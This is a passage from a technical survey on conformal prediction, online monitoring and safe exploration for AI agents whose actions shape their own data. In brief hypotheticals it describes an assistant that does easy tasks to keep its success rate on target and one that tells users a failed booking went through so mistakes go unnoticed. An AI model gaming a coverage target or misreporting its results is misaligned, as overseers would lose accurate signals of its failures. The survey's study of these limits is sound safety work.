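A third approach certifies the part of a run before the first error. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) give each step of a chain of reasoning a risk score and keep the longest opening stretch, or prefix, in which no score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold can only lengthen a prefix, so an error in a prefix remains there at every higher threshold. With 199 labelled runs and a 5% limit on the chance that a kept prefix contains an error, the engineer picks the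 highest threshold at which at most nine of the kept prefixes contain one, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 5%.

A poor risk score leads to short or empty prefixes, but the guarantee still holds. At a 5% limit, the method kept 97% of steps in arithmetic problems and 82% in school mathematics problems. Accepting or rejecting whole chains kept 96% and 78%, though the difference for school mathematics was within the margin of error. On most of the datasets, new attempts that started from the certified prefix gave more accurate answers than the standard alternatives.

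These chains of reasoning were complete, and no one had acted on them. An agent could pause before the first step whose score exceeds the threshold, if each score is available before the step happens. The guarantee would then cover the steps before the pause but not the rest of the task, because a person could rearrange the folder during the pause and create a situation that the calibration runs didn't include.

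*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) locates errors in runs that have already failed. Each calibration case is a failed run labelled with its decisive error, the earliest one from which the agents could not recover. For a new failure, the method returns an unbroken range of steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability. Feng and colleagues then reset the agents to a point before this range to let them correct their own mistakes. This works only if somebody can restore the earlier state, which is possible for a saved folder but not for a sent email.

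### After a change of policy

No method's calibration automatically survives an update to the agent, because its actions at early steps decide which states it meets later.

| Method | What still holds under the new policy | What the engineer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | The chance of any error is at most the sum of the steps' error rates | The calibration of every step after the first change |
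| One threshold for whole runs | An error-free run is one whose highest score is below the threshold | The threshold |
| Stage-wise risks in a cascade | The stages' risks add up exactly | The certification of every stage whose answers or questions change |
| Certified prefixes | A higher threshold never shortens a prefix | The threshold |

The argument about the first mistake limits how much coverage a guarantee can lose after a small policy update. Suppose the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old one's by at most 0.1% in total variation distance in every state, and the environment responds as before. Runs of the two policies can then be paired so that the chance they ever differ over 50 steps is at most 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. A 95% guarantee for whole runs under the old policy therefore still covers at least 90.1% of runs under the new one. If the policies differ by up to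 1% at each step, the guaranteed coverage falls to about 55%.

The engineer can also reweight the old runs. Each run's weight is the product, over its steps, of the new policy's probability for the action divided by the old policy's. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel, as in feedback covariate shift. But small differences between the policies multiply over the steps, so longer runs provide less information after reweighting. If each action is equally likely to have become 20% more or 20% less probable, 1,000 runs of 50 steps provide about as much information as 140 unweighted runs, and 1,000 runs of 100 steps about as much as 20.

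Reweighting can't help if the surroundings change too. Li took classifiers calibrated on one set of network traffic and ran them on another. The prediction sets never contained the true category, even where the classifier's best guess was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, so an operator would at least have noticed the failure without labels.

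## Online conformal methods and what their long-run coverage promises

Most of the methods so far calibrate an agent before it acts, using records that its own actions or other people's reactions may make obsolete. With online methods, an engineer instead corrects the threshold while the agent is in use, after seeing how each case turns out. Prinster and colleagues describe weighted methods as proactive, because they adjust for a shift that the agent's choices are about to cause. Online methods react to errors that have already happened, so the engineer doesn't need to know what caused them.

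### How adaptive conformal inference works

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the online method on which most later ones build. Adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, replaces the fixed α with a level α_t that changes at every step. The threshold at step t is the 1 − α_t quantile of the available scores, so a lower level gives a larger prediction set. Once the outcome is known, the level changes to

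α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each hit raises the level by 0.001 and each miss lowers it by 0.009, so nine hits cancel one miss. The set contains every possible outcome when the level is below 0 and is empty when the level is above 1.

The share of misses approaches α, and the proof is short:

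1. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Below 0, the set can't miss, so the level rises. Above 1, the set must miss, so the level falls. No single step is larger than γ.
2. Adding up all T updates gives α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).
3. The average error therefore differs from α by exactly (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(Tγ). By step 1, the size of this is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

If the level starts at 0.1 and γ is 0.01, the average error is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 0.91 points after 10,000.

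A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the sets more erratic. With γ = 1, the bound after 1,000 steps is only 0.19 percentage points, but a single miss lowers the level from 0.1 to −0.8, and the next eight sets contain every possible outcome. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments, which gave fairly steady levels but a bound of 18.1 points after 1,000 steps.

### Data that the agent itself produces

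The arithmetic in all three steps is the same whether the outcomes are independent draws, the choices of a hostile opponent or the results of the agent's own actions. ACI's long-run coverage guarantee therefore holds even for the delivery firm whose couriers treat the latest quoted time as their deadline.

The usefulness of the firm's intervals depends on which scores it uses. With these couriers, it needs a margin of ±24 minutes to cover 80% of orders. If the firm takes its quantiles from recent orders, its margin can grow to about 24 minutes. If it keeps using its original nine orders, its finite margins can't exceed 20 minutes, the largest error among them, so none is wide enough. The level then sometimes falls below 0, and the firm gives an infinite interval, telling the customer that the meal could arrive at any time. If ±20 minutes covers 75% of orders, a fifth of the intervals have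 to be infinite to bring average coverage up to 80%.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock-market volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, which they ordered by time zone to imitate election night. The target was 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well below it for long stretches, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage, averaged over about two years of trading days, varied no more than chance would produce. The predictions could not affect either dataset, so the support for ACI under feedback comes from the proof rather than these tests.

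The same experiments show that the bound allows large swings in coverage. When Gibbs and Candès measured errors in absolute terms instead of relative to predicted volatility, coverage swung much further from 90%, although the long-run guarantee was the same.

### What an average over the past allows

An algorithm can meet a long-run coverage target without looking at any data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that gives the largest possible set nine times in ten and the smallest possible set otherwise. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) checks its coverage measurements with a similar "Trivial Predictor", which gives infinite and empty sets. These sets are useless, even though the predictor's coverage is exactly right at the end of every cycle of ten.

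More serious methods are sometimes designed to do the same thing. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) analyses a rule that publishes an empty set whenever another hit would make the running error too low. The paper proves that even a forecaster who knows the correct sets must sometimes depart from them to keep the average within strict limits.

ACI can also miss the same kind of case forever. Suppose the delivery firm has a 90% target and gets nine city orders followed by one suburban order, over and over. Its current margin covers every city order and no suburban one. The nine hits together raise the level by 0.009 and the miss lowers it by 0.009, so ACI never corrects the problem as long as these changes don't affect which orders the margin covers.

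An agent that chooses its own cases can create such a pattern itself. If an office assistant does nine trivial tasks for each difficult one, it can fail at every difficult task and still be right 90% of the time. ACI also counts all misses equally, whatever their size. If the assistant deletes the payroll records during a difficult task, that counts as one miss, the same as a delivery interval that was a minute too narrow.

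The coverage guarantee is much stronger when the data are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a conformal method learns from exchangeable data as they arrive, coverage holds at every step and the misses at different steps are independent. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out that for arbitrary data, guaranteeing coverage of the next outcome would essentially require a set containing every possible outcome, which is why online methods guarantee only average coverage over time.

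Gibbs and Candès do bound the error at single steps, but they need more assumptions. In their model, the environment changes by its own rules, and each outcome depends only on the environment's current state. An agent that influences later outcomes violates this assumption. The bound is also loose. If the level that would give exactly 90% coverage moves by an average of 0.01 percentage points per step, the bound allows a typical gap of about 12 percentage points between the actual miss rate and the target, even with the best step size for that rate of change.

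*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that keeps coverage on target overall, among the cases that received the same threshold, and within any groups the user lists in advance. The trivial algorithm fails the same-threshold requirement because its full sets always cover the outcome and its empty sets never do. If the delivery firm lists the suburbs as a group, the group requirement rules out a margin that always misses there. These are still averages over the past, and they protect only the groups the user listed.

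### Late, missing and false feedback

ACI needs feedback on whether each set missed. If that feedback always arrives d steps late, the proof still works, but the level can overshoot its limits by (d + 1)γ instead of γ. When the hotel assistant gets its ratings 30 bookings late, the bound after 1,000 ratings rises from 9.1 to 12.1 points. The immediate effect is worse than this suggests, because if guest houses suddenly get worse, the assistant can miss 30 ratings in a row before its level moves. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that the length of the delay matters less than whether the late feedback is still useful for predicting the current outcome.

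The learner does not always see the outcome it tried to predict. In the setting of *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), it sees the outcome only if its prediction set contained it. For example, a shop that suggests five products learns which one a customer wanted only if it was among the five. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) considers a harder case, in which the learner sees the outcome only when it declines to predict and asks for the outcome instead.

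The agent's own actions may determine which outcomes are missing. ACI's proof allows for shifts that the agent causes, as the couriers show, although *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) describes ACI and related methods as suited to shifts that the learner doesn't cause. But the proof covers only the cases whose outcomes the agent sees. For example, a bank that runs ACI on its loans can hold coverage at 90% among the 60% of applicants it accepts. If its sets would cover only half of the applicants it rejects, coverage over all applicants is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

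The feedback must also be accurate. If users notice only half of an assistant's mistakes, ACI keeps the rate of noticed mistakes at 10%, so the real rate is about 20%. An agent can also cause users to miss mistakes, for example by telling them that a failed booking went through.

### Regret and policy regret

ACI is closely related to the no-regret algorithms that Farina and Perdomo use to find stable mixtures. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, explain that ACI-type updates are gradient descent steps on the pinball loss. For a coverage target q, this loss grows by q for each unit a threshold is too low and by 1 − q for each unit it is too high. The q-th quantile of the scores minimizes this loss, so low regret might seem to lead to correct coverage.

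Low regret does not guarantee coverage. In one of the paper's examples, the target is 50% and the true scores alternate between 0.5 and 1. A learner that alternates between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9 is always 0.1 too low, so its prediction sets never contain the outcome. Its pinball loss is still only 0.05 per step, compared with an average of 0.125 for the best fixed threshold. The trivial algorithm has correct coverage, but its regret grows in proportion to time.

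Ramalingam and colleagues show that a stricter standard, swap regret, removes the mismatch. It compares the learner with the best alternative separately for each threshold the learner used. In the example, 0.5 would have been better on the steps where the learner chose 0.4. If the scores are spread out enough, low swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage at each threshold, the property that Bastani and colleagues guarantee. Ramalingam and colleagues also extend ACI to several overlapping groups, and in their experiments this version reached the target faster than Bastani and colleagues' method.

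All of these comparisons use the data that actually occurred. When the delivery firm quotes ±24 minutes, 80% of errors are within 24 minutes, so 24 minutes is the best threshold for those orders and the firm has no swap regret. But if the firm had never shown customers or couriers an interval, 80% of errors would have been within 12 minutes. Regret doesn't measure this difference, because its calculation changes the firm's thresholds but keeps the couriers' behaviour fixed.

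Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to capture what regret leaves out. If f_t is the loss at step t and may depend on all actions so far, ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with the sum of

f_t(the learner's actions up to t − 1, then y),

while policy regret compares it with the sum of

f_t(y, y, …, y),

the loss if the learner had chosen y from the beginning and the world had reacted to that. Arora and colleagues note that the first comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the world responds to the learner's real actions while the learner secretly takes other ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) agrees that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

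The crowdfunding site from earlier has no regret at its stable forecast of 0.6, because no other forecast has a lower loss on the campaigns that took place. Always posting 1 would have reduced the loss from 0.24 to 0.20, so the site's policy regret is 0.04 per campaign. Low regret leads a forecaster to a performatively stable model, while low policy regret leads it to one that is close to performatively optimal.

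The gap between regret and policy regret can be as large as possible. In the newspaper example, banks fail 90% of the time if the newspaper forecasts at least 50%, and 10% of the time otherwise. Suppose the loss is 1 for each failure. Changing a forecast after the fact doesn't change which banks failed, so the newspaper's regret is zero whatever it printed. If it printed 90% every time, its policy regret is 0.8 per bank.

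Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every environment. For example, an agency might blacklist an assistant because of its first booking, and every later booking would then fail whatever the assistant did. The assistant would have zero regret, because no later action would have helped, but its policy regret would grow with every failure. For any algorithm, there is an environment where a first action the algorithm might take makes all later actions fail in this way.

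Low policy regret is possible when the loss at each step depends only on the current action and the m before it. The learner repeats each action for a batch of steps, long enough for earlier actions to stop affecting the loss, and then learns from the batch's average loss. Suppose an ordinary algorithm has regret of at most √T after T steps, or 1,000 after a million steps. If m is 1 and each batch has 100 steps, the bound on policy regret over the same million steps is about 20,000, or 0.02 per step instead of 0.001.

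A courier who reacts only to the latest quote has this kind of short memory, but a shared folder may keep the effects of every action an assistant has taken in it.

### Adjusting actions directly

An agent doesn't always need prediction sets. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply ACI's update to a number λ that controls how boldly an agent acts. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1 and the permitted average loss is ε, the update is

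λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − loss_t),

where η is the learning rate. A high loss makes the agent more cautious, and a low one lets it become bolder.

For prediction sets, a safe choice always exists, because the set can contain everything. For actions, Lekeufack and colleagues have to assume it. They require a value λ_safe such that if λ stays at or below it for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever happens in the world. K can be above 1 because even a very cautious robot may need time to change course. If λ starts no lower than λ_safe − η, the average loss after t steps (for t ≥ K) is then at most

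ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K]/t.

As for ACI, the proof adds up the updates and doesn't depend on what causes the losses. Suppose an office assistant is allowed to merge files wrongly in 5% of cases, and λ = 0 means that it leaves all files alone. If λ starts at 0.5, η is 0.05 and caution takes effect at once (K = 1), the average loss after 1,000 decisions is at most 5% + 11/1,000 = 6.1%. If caution takes 50 steps to take effect (K = 50), the limit is 11%.

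The assumption that a cautious enough decision always exists is the weak point when an agent's actions have lasting effects. It has to hold after every possible history, including those in which the agent has already made a serious mistake. If the assistant has deleted a file that every later task needs, leaving the other files alone no longer keeps the loss low. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which applies the theory to groups of robots, also needs this assumption.

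In Lekeufack and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated robot moves through a crowd filmed by a drone. Its cost function rewards reaching a goal and staying away from people, and λ sets the balance between the two. The target is an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
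| Always cautious | Never arrives | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |
| Conformal controller, lowest learning rate | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, highest learning rate | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |

The controller with the lowest learning rate collided with a person even though its average distance from people was well above the target. The planner that ignored people also exceeded the target. Average distance is a poor measure of safety here because long stretches on empty ground offset a collision in the average.

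A planner that used ACI to build prediction sets around people took about 25 to 27 seconds and also had collisions. When the sets left it no free path, it stopped, and people sometimes walked into it, so standing still was not safe in this test. But the people in the film could not see the robot, and pedestrians who could see it would probably have walked around it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the controller performs when people react to it.

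In a simulated factory, the agent's actions did affect its data. A robot picked items from a conveyor belt, and the chance of a failed grasp grew with the belt's speed. Without knowing this relation, the controller kept failures at or below 5% and did as well as a planner that knew the right speed in advance. However, failures depended only on the belt's current speed, so slowing down always reduced them immediately. In a third simulation, of stock trading, the controller kept losses near the permitted 25% a year even with misleading forecasts. Lekeufack and colleagues give no guarantee on what the agent achieves, and an agent that never trades would also stay within the limit.

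### Monitoring by betting

An engineer may prefer to detect a change in conditions rather than let the threshold adapt to it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on conformal test martingales, which turn monitoring into a betting game. For each new case, the monitor computes a p-value, roughly the share of scores at least as large as the new one. If the data are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and earlier p-values don't help predict the next one.

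The monitor starts with $1 and bets that the p-values are not uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If it bets on small values, a p-value of p multiplies its money by 1.5 − p. An unusually large error with p = 0.05 turns $1 into $1.45, and an ordinary one with p = 0.5 leaves it unchanged. The game is fair as long as the data are exchangeable, so the probability that the monitor's money ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. If the alarm is set at $100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the system runs.

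An alarm is evidence of change, but the change may be harmless. In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the mix of people, which increased coverage, and the standard monitor still raised an alarm. Their version first reweights the old cases to match the new inputs. It then tests whether those weights are accurate and whether the relation between input and outcome has stayed the same, so it raised no alarm in this test.

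WATCH also runs a second monitor that tracks only the inputs. If both monitors detect a change, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to correct. If only the main monitor detects one, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. Neither result shows whether the agent or something else caused the change.

The alarm always comes late. Since no bet multiplies the money by more than 1.5, reaching $100 takes at least 12 cases, however extreme they are. In tests where the relation of outcome to input changed suddenly, the average delay was much longer:

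| Data | WATCH | Direct test of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

*Average number of cases between the change and the alarm, with a false-alarm limit of 1%.*

If a change raised the hotel assistant's miss rate from 10% to 50%, a delay of 116 bookings would mean about 46 extra misses before the alarm. A version that allows one false alarm every 20,000 cases on average detected the change only slightly faster, after 102 to 156 cases. The monitor also needs true outcomes, so late ratings delay the alarm further.

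Prinster and colleagues mention AI agents only as future work, and a correction to their main theorem suggests why agents are difficult. The theorem now requires that each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. An assistant that avoids whichever hotel most recently gave it a poor result violates this condition, so the proof of the limit on false alarms no longer covers it.

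Even when the condition is met, a monitor may not detect the feedback. In the policing urn with equal crime rates, the recorded incidents are exchangeable even though each patrol influences the next. So a standard monitor of those records has at most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm, even if nearly all the patrols end up in one area.

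## Test episodes that reset and deployment worlds that do not

Engineers would rather find harmful feedback before release than monitor for it afterwards. They usually test an agent in episodes. Before each task, they reset a copy of the agent's environment to the same starting state, then let the agent do the task and record the result. In deployment, nobody resets the environment between tasks, so the office assistant starts its hundredth task with the folder as its first 99 tasks left it.

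### Many fresh starts or one long history

In a reset test, every run starts in a state drawn from the same distribution ρ, independently of earlier runs. If the agent also stays the same and keeps no memory between runs, the results are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable. In a persistent world, only the first state comes from ρ. Each later state depends on the previous one and on what the agent did there, so every result can depend on every earlier action.

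Many real arrangements lie in between. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, describe them by ε, the chance at each step that somebody puts the environment back in a starting state. Resets come every 1/ε steps on average. Training environments typically reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, or after a few seconds to a few minutes. For a real robot, Sharma and colleagues think it may be reasonable to intervene every few hours or days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

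Suppose the office assistant has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure, such as permanently losing a contract, on a task in a folder it has never touched. Each task leaves behind duplicate names and half-moved files, which add 0.05 percentage points to the risk of every later task.

| Tasks completed | Risk of the latest task in the persistent folder | Chance of no failure so far, predicted from reset tests | Actual chance of no failure so far |
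|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55% | 99% | 97% |
| 50 | 2.55% | 95% | 51% |
| 100 | 5.05% | 90% | 7% |

The reset tests measure the risk of a first task correctly, and 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 90%. More tests would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise. A short pilot might not reveal the problem either. In 100 offices with ten tasks each, the firm would see about three failures instead of the one it expected, which could be bad luck. Unlike errors that compound within one task, this growth in risk doesn't need a first mistake, because successful tasks also leave traces.

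### Averages over runs and averages over time

A reset test measures an average over many runs, but the owner of one assistant experiences an average over time. A process is ergodic if the two averages are equal. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) illustrates the difference with a bet that the physicist Ole Peters discussed in a 2019 article on economics. A player repeatedly stakes all her money on a coin toss. Heads increases her wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%.

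Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with equal numbers of heads and tails loses about 5% per round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,150 because a few players become very rich, while the median player has 52 cents. About 14% of players are ahead after 100 rounds, and only about one in 7,000 is ahead after 1,000.

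The result depends on whether wins and losses multiply, as they do here, or add up, and *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) compares the two cases. They add up when a player stakes a fresh $100 each round and either wins $50 or loses $40, and her average gain per round then approaches $5 over time. A test that resets after each episode is like staking a fresh $100, so its average is correct for this player but wrong for one who must bet whatever she has after the previous round.

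The same confusion can cause training to produce a losing strategy. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, let the player choose what fraction of her wealth to stake. The average over players is highest if she stakes everything. Her own long-run growth is highest, at about 0.6% per round, if she stakes a quarter, and it is negative if she stakes more than half. They report that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to stake less than everything but still ended with less money than it started with. People may do better than PPO. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) describes an experiment in which people became more cautious when gains and losses multiplied, and their choices came close to those that maximize long-run growth. Economists can also arrive at a stake of a quarter with an ordinary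 expected-value calculation if they average the logarithm of wealth instead of wealth itself.

Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that can drive through a crowd or around it. The direct route earns 90 points per delivery, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route earns 80 points. If a test supplies a new robot for every trip, the direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. If there is only one robot, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards, and the expected total for the direct route never exceeds 8,910 points.

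The two averages provably agree in the long run if the environment has finitely many states and, under the agent's policy, always ends up in the same group of states without cycling through them at fixed intervals. An agent can meet this condition and still be unsafe. A robot that always takes the direct route is certain to be destroyed eventually, so both long-run averages are zero. Its test result is misleading because the test measures only first trips.

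Exchangeability doesn't guarantee ergodicity either. In the policing urn with equal crime rates, the recorded incidents are exchangeable. Each area gets 50% of patrols on average across many cities, but a single city may send 85% of its patrols to one area forever.

### One deployment is one case

Whole task histories can be exchangeable even when the tasks within them are not, as in the persistent folder, where later tasks are riskier. If a firm installs the same assistant in ten similar offices, and nothing that happens in one office affects another, an engineer can treat each office's first 100 tasks as a single calibration case, scored by the number of lost files.

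The new office counts as only one case, however many tasks the assistant does there. For 90% coverage, the engineer needs at least nine earlier offices. With exactly nine, her upper limit for the tenth is the largest number of files lost in any of them. The assistant does 900 tasks across those nine offices, which would have counted as 900 cases in a reset test.

The offices must also stay comparable. If the firm updates the assistant after the fifth office, or if the assistant keeps what it learned in one office when it moves to the next, the tenth office's history no longer comes from the same distribution as the first's.

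An engineer can get more cases from one history if the effects of each action fade. If conditions are otherwise steady and no effect lasts longer than 20 tasks, she can alternate between using 20 tasks and skipping 20, which turns 1,000 tasks into 25 nearly independent cases. This doesn't work for a deleted contract, because the effects of the deletion never fade. Online conformal methods don't need data from other offices, but they control the average over one office's past tasks.

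### Populations that remember earlier models

In the basic theory of performative prediction, people react to each model as if it were the first. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets their reaction depend on the past as well. It replaces the distribution map with a transition map Tr, which takes the current distribution d and the newly deployed model θ and returns the next distribution, Tr(d; θ).

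Suppose the crowdfunding site's donors change their habits slowly, so that in each round the success rate moves only a fifth of the way towards 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the site keeps any one forecast θ for long enough, the success rate still settles at 0.3 + 0.5θ, so the stable forecast is still 0.6 and the optimal one is still 1. But each round of retraining closes a tenth of the gap to the stable forecast instead of half.

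Short trials become misleading because the loss rises before it falls. If the site switches its forecast from 0.6 to 1, the success rate rises only to 64% in the first round, and the loss jumps from 0.24 to 0.36. The loss doesn't fall below 0.24 until the eighth round, and it approaches 0.20 only later. A one-round trial would therefore lead the site to reject the forecast with the lowest long-run loss. The trial would also leave the success rate at 64%, so the next trial would start with a different population.

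Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges under conditions like those of the memoryless theory. The transition map must be ε-jointly sensitive, meaning that a change of one unit in either the current distribution or the model moves the next distribution by at most ε. The argument has two steps:

1. If two situations differ by a total of Δ in their distributions and models, the next distributions differ by at most εΔ.
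2. Retraining on these distributions gives models that differ by at most β/γ times as much, where β and γ again measure the smoothness and curvature of the loss. The new total difference is therefore at most ε(1 + β/γ)Δ.

If ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, the differences shrink every round, and retraining converges to a single pair of model and distribution. Without memory, εβ/γ only had to be below 1. Brown and colleagues show that the stricter condition is sometimes necessary. If the next outcome is always 1 + εd + εθ and the loss is squared error, each round multiplies the gap between successive models by 2ε, so with ε = 0.6 the gap grows every round.

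The condition can also be stricter than convergence requires. For the slow donors, ε must be at least 0.8 because the next success rate depends heavily on the current one, so the theorem doesn't apply. Retraining still converges because the donors react only weakly to the forecast itself.

Brown and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest loss once the population has settled. Their bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is 1/(1 − ε) times the bound for the memoryless case, or five times as large at ε = 0.8. In a simulation based on credit records, they divided applicants into three groups, which reacted to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest, whether the bank retrained every round or waited for every group to catch up.

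Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is. The time a population needs to settle also varies widely. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic may adapt to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's model works.

Farina and Perdomo let each round's distribution depend in any way on all models so far. They prove that a no-regret algorithm still produces a stable sequence, meaning that no single fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually arose. Like ordinary regret, this comparison keeps the history fixed, so if an early model drove away half of a site's customers, a stable sequence may fit only the half that remain.

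### Learning without resets

Reinforcement learning normally depends on resets, because an agent has to practise a task many times. Sharma and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on two simulated animals, a running cheetah and a fish that has to reach a target, and increased the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000. Performance dropped sharply for both.

The causes differed. The cheetah can run on an endless plain, so it doesn't need resets to keep practising, and a change to the learning algorithm largely fixed the problem. The same change did not help the fish, which has to move away from the target after reaching it before it can practise again, and had not been trained to do so.

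They also built a benchmark of six robot tasks with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, and scored each method in two ways. The deployment score tests the finished policy from restored starting states. The continuing score is the average reward over the whole training period, during which the robot has to live with the results of its own actions. In one task, a gripper has to bring a mug to a marked place on a table:

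| Method | Deployment score (maximum 1) | Continuing score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 0.32 | 0.012 |
| Alternates between doing and undoing the task | 0.94 | 0.005 |
| Seeks unfamiliar states between attempts | 0.96 | 0.001 |
| Practises from a planned series of starting points | 0.98 | 0.009 |

The standard method has the worst deployment score and the best continuing score because it tends to stay at the goal and collect reward there instead of practising. An engineer who used reset tests to choose a method for a robot that has to keep one table tidy would choose wrongly, and so would one who used continuing scores to choose a method for a robot whose task resets.

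These methods still depended on resets in other tasks. A robot learned to insert a peg into a hole every time with frequent resets, but no method succeeded in more than 2% of trials without them. On the mug task, though, learning without frequent resets made policies more robust. When the mug and gripper started in random positions, the score of a policy trained with frequent resets fell by 37%, compared with 14% and 2% for two policies trained without them. All these results come from simulations, with five training runs per method.

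An agent could also learn to reset its environment. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to return the environment from any state to the distribution of starting states. If an office assistant could do this perfectly after every task, its deployment would again consist of separate episodes, and the results of reset tests would apply. However, it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

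### States with no return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, note that most guarantees for exploring agents assume that every state can be reached from every other. This is usually false for physical systems. For example, a crashed helicopter can't fly back to where it started. They therefore require the agent's policy to be δ-safe, which means that if somebody stops the agent at a random time, some return policy brings it back to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works.

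A simpler rule that lists forbidden states and actions fails because the same action can be part of a safe plan and an unsafe one. A delivery robot may have to cross a busy road once to get home, but a robot that crosses it all day will eventually be hit by a car. Requiring only that a way back exists also fails, because the agent may not know which way it is. Suppose one of two drives holds the backup of a folder, and opening the wrong one erases everything. The folder can be restored, but an assistant that doesn't know which drive to open has only a 50% chance of restoring it.

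Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. This condition replaces the uncertain environment with its average and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. The resulting policies are δ-safe, but the agent may avoid some places it could have explored safely. The guarantee also covers only one trip at a time, so the risk can add up over many trips.

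An agent that cannot be reset needs to avoid getting stuck as well as avoid immediate danger. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compares exploration methods for a simulated rover near a crater. When the method checked whether each step was safe but not whether the rover could return, the rover quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. With the full method, which checked both, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

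Another remedy is to have a knowledgeable mentor explore while the agent learns from the results, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proposes. The paper argues that agents designed to become optimal in every possible environment are dangerous because they have to keep trying actions, including ones that would destroy them.

In 2024, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. In their model, the agent tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They prove that, without further assumptions, an agent must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, the agent can come close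 to the mentor's safety while asking less and less often. A 2025 follow-up with Juan Liévano-Karim extends the approach to environments where actions have irreversible effects on later states.

For the office assistant, this means asking the clerk before an unfamiliar deletion and then applying her answer to similar files. The second assumption is the more doubtful one because two files with nearly the same name can be a draft and the only signed copy. The agent also has to recognize that it needs help while help is still useful. Lin and colleagues warn that agents often make irreversible mistakes early and confidently, so a confidence score at the end of the task comes too late to prevent them.

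### Evaluations that keep their state

Some recent evaluations let the effects of an agent's actions build up. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business, and yesterday's orders and prices determine today's stock and cash. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered from these errors. A model could therefore have a high average profit and still fail badly in a single run. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

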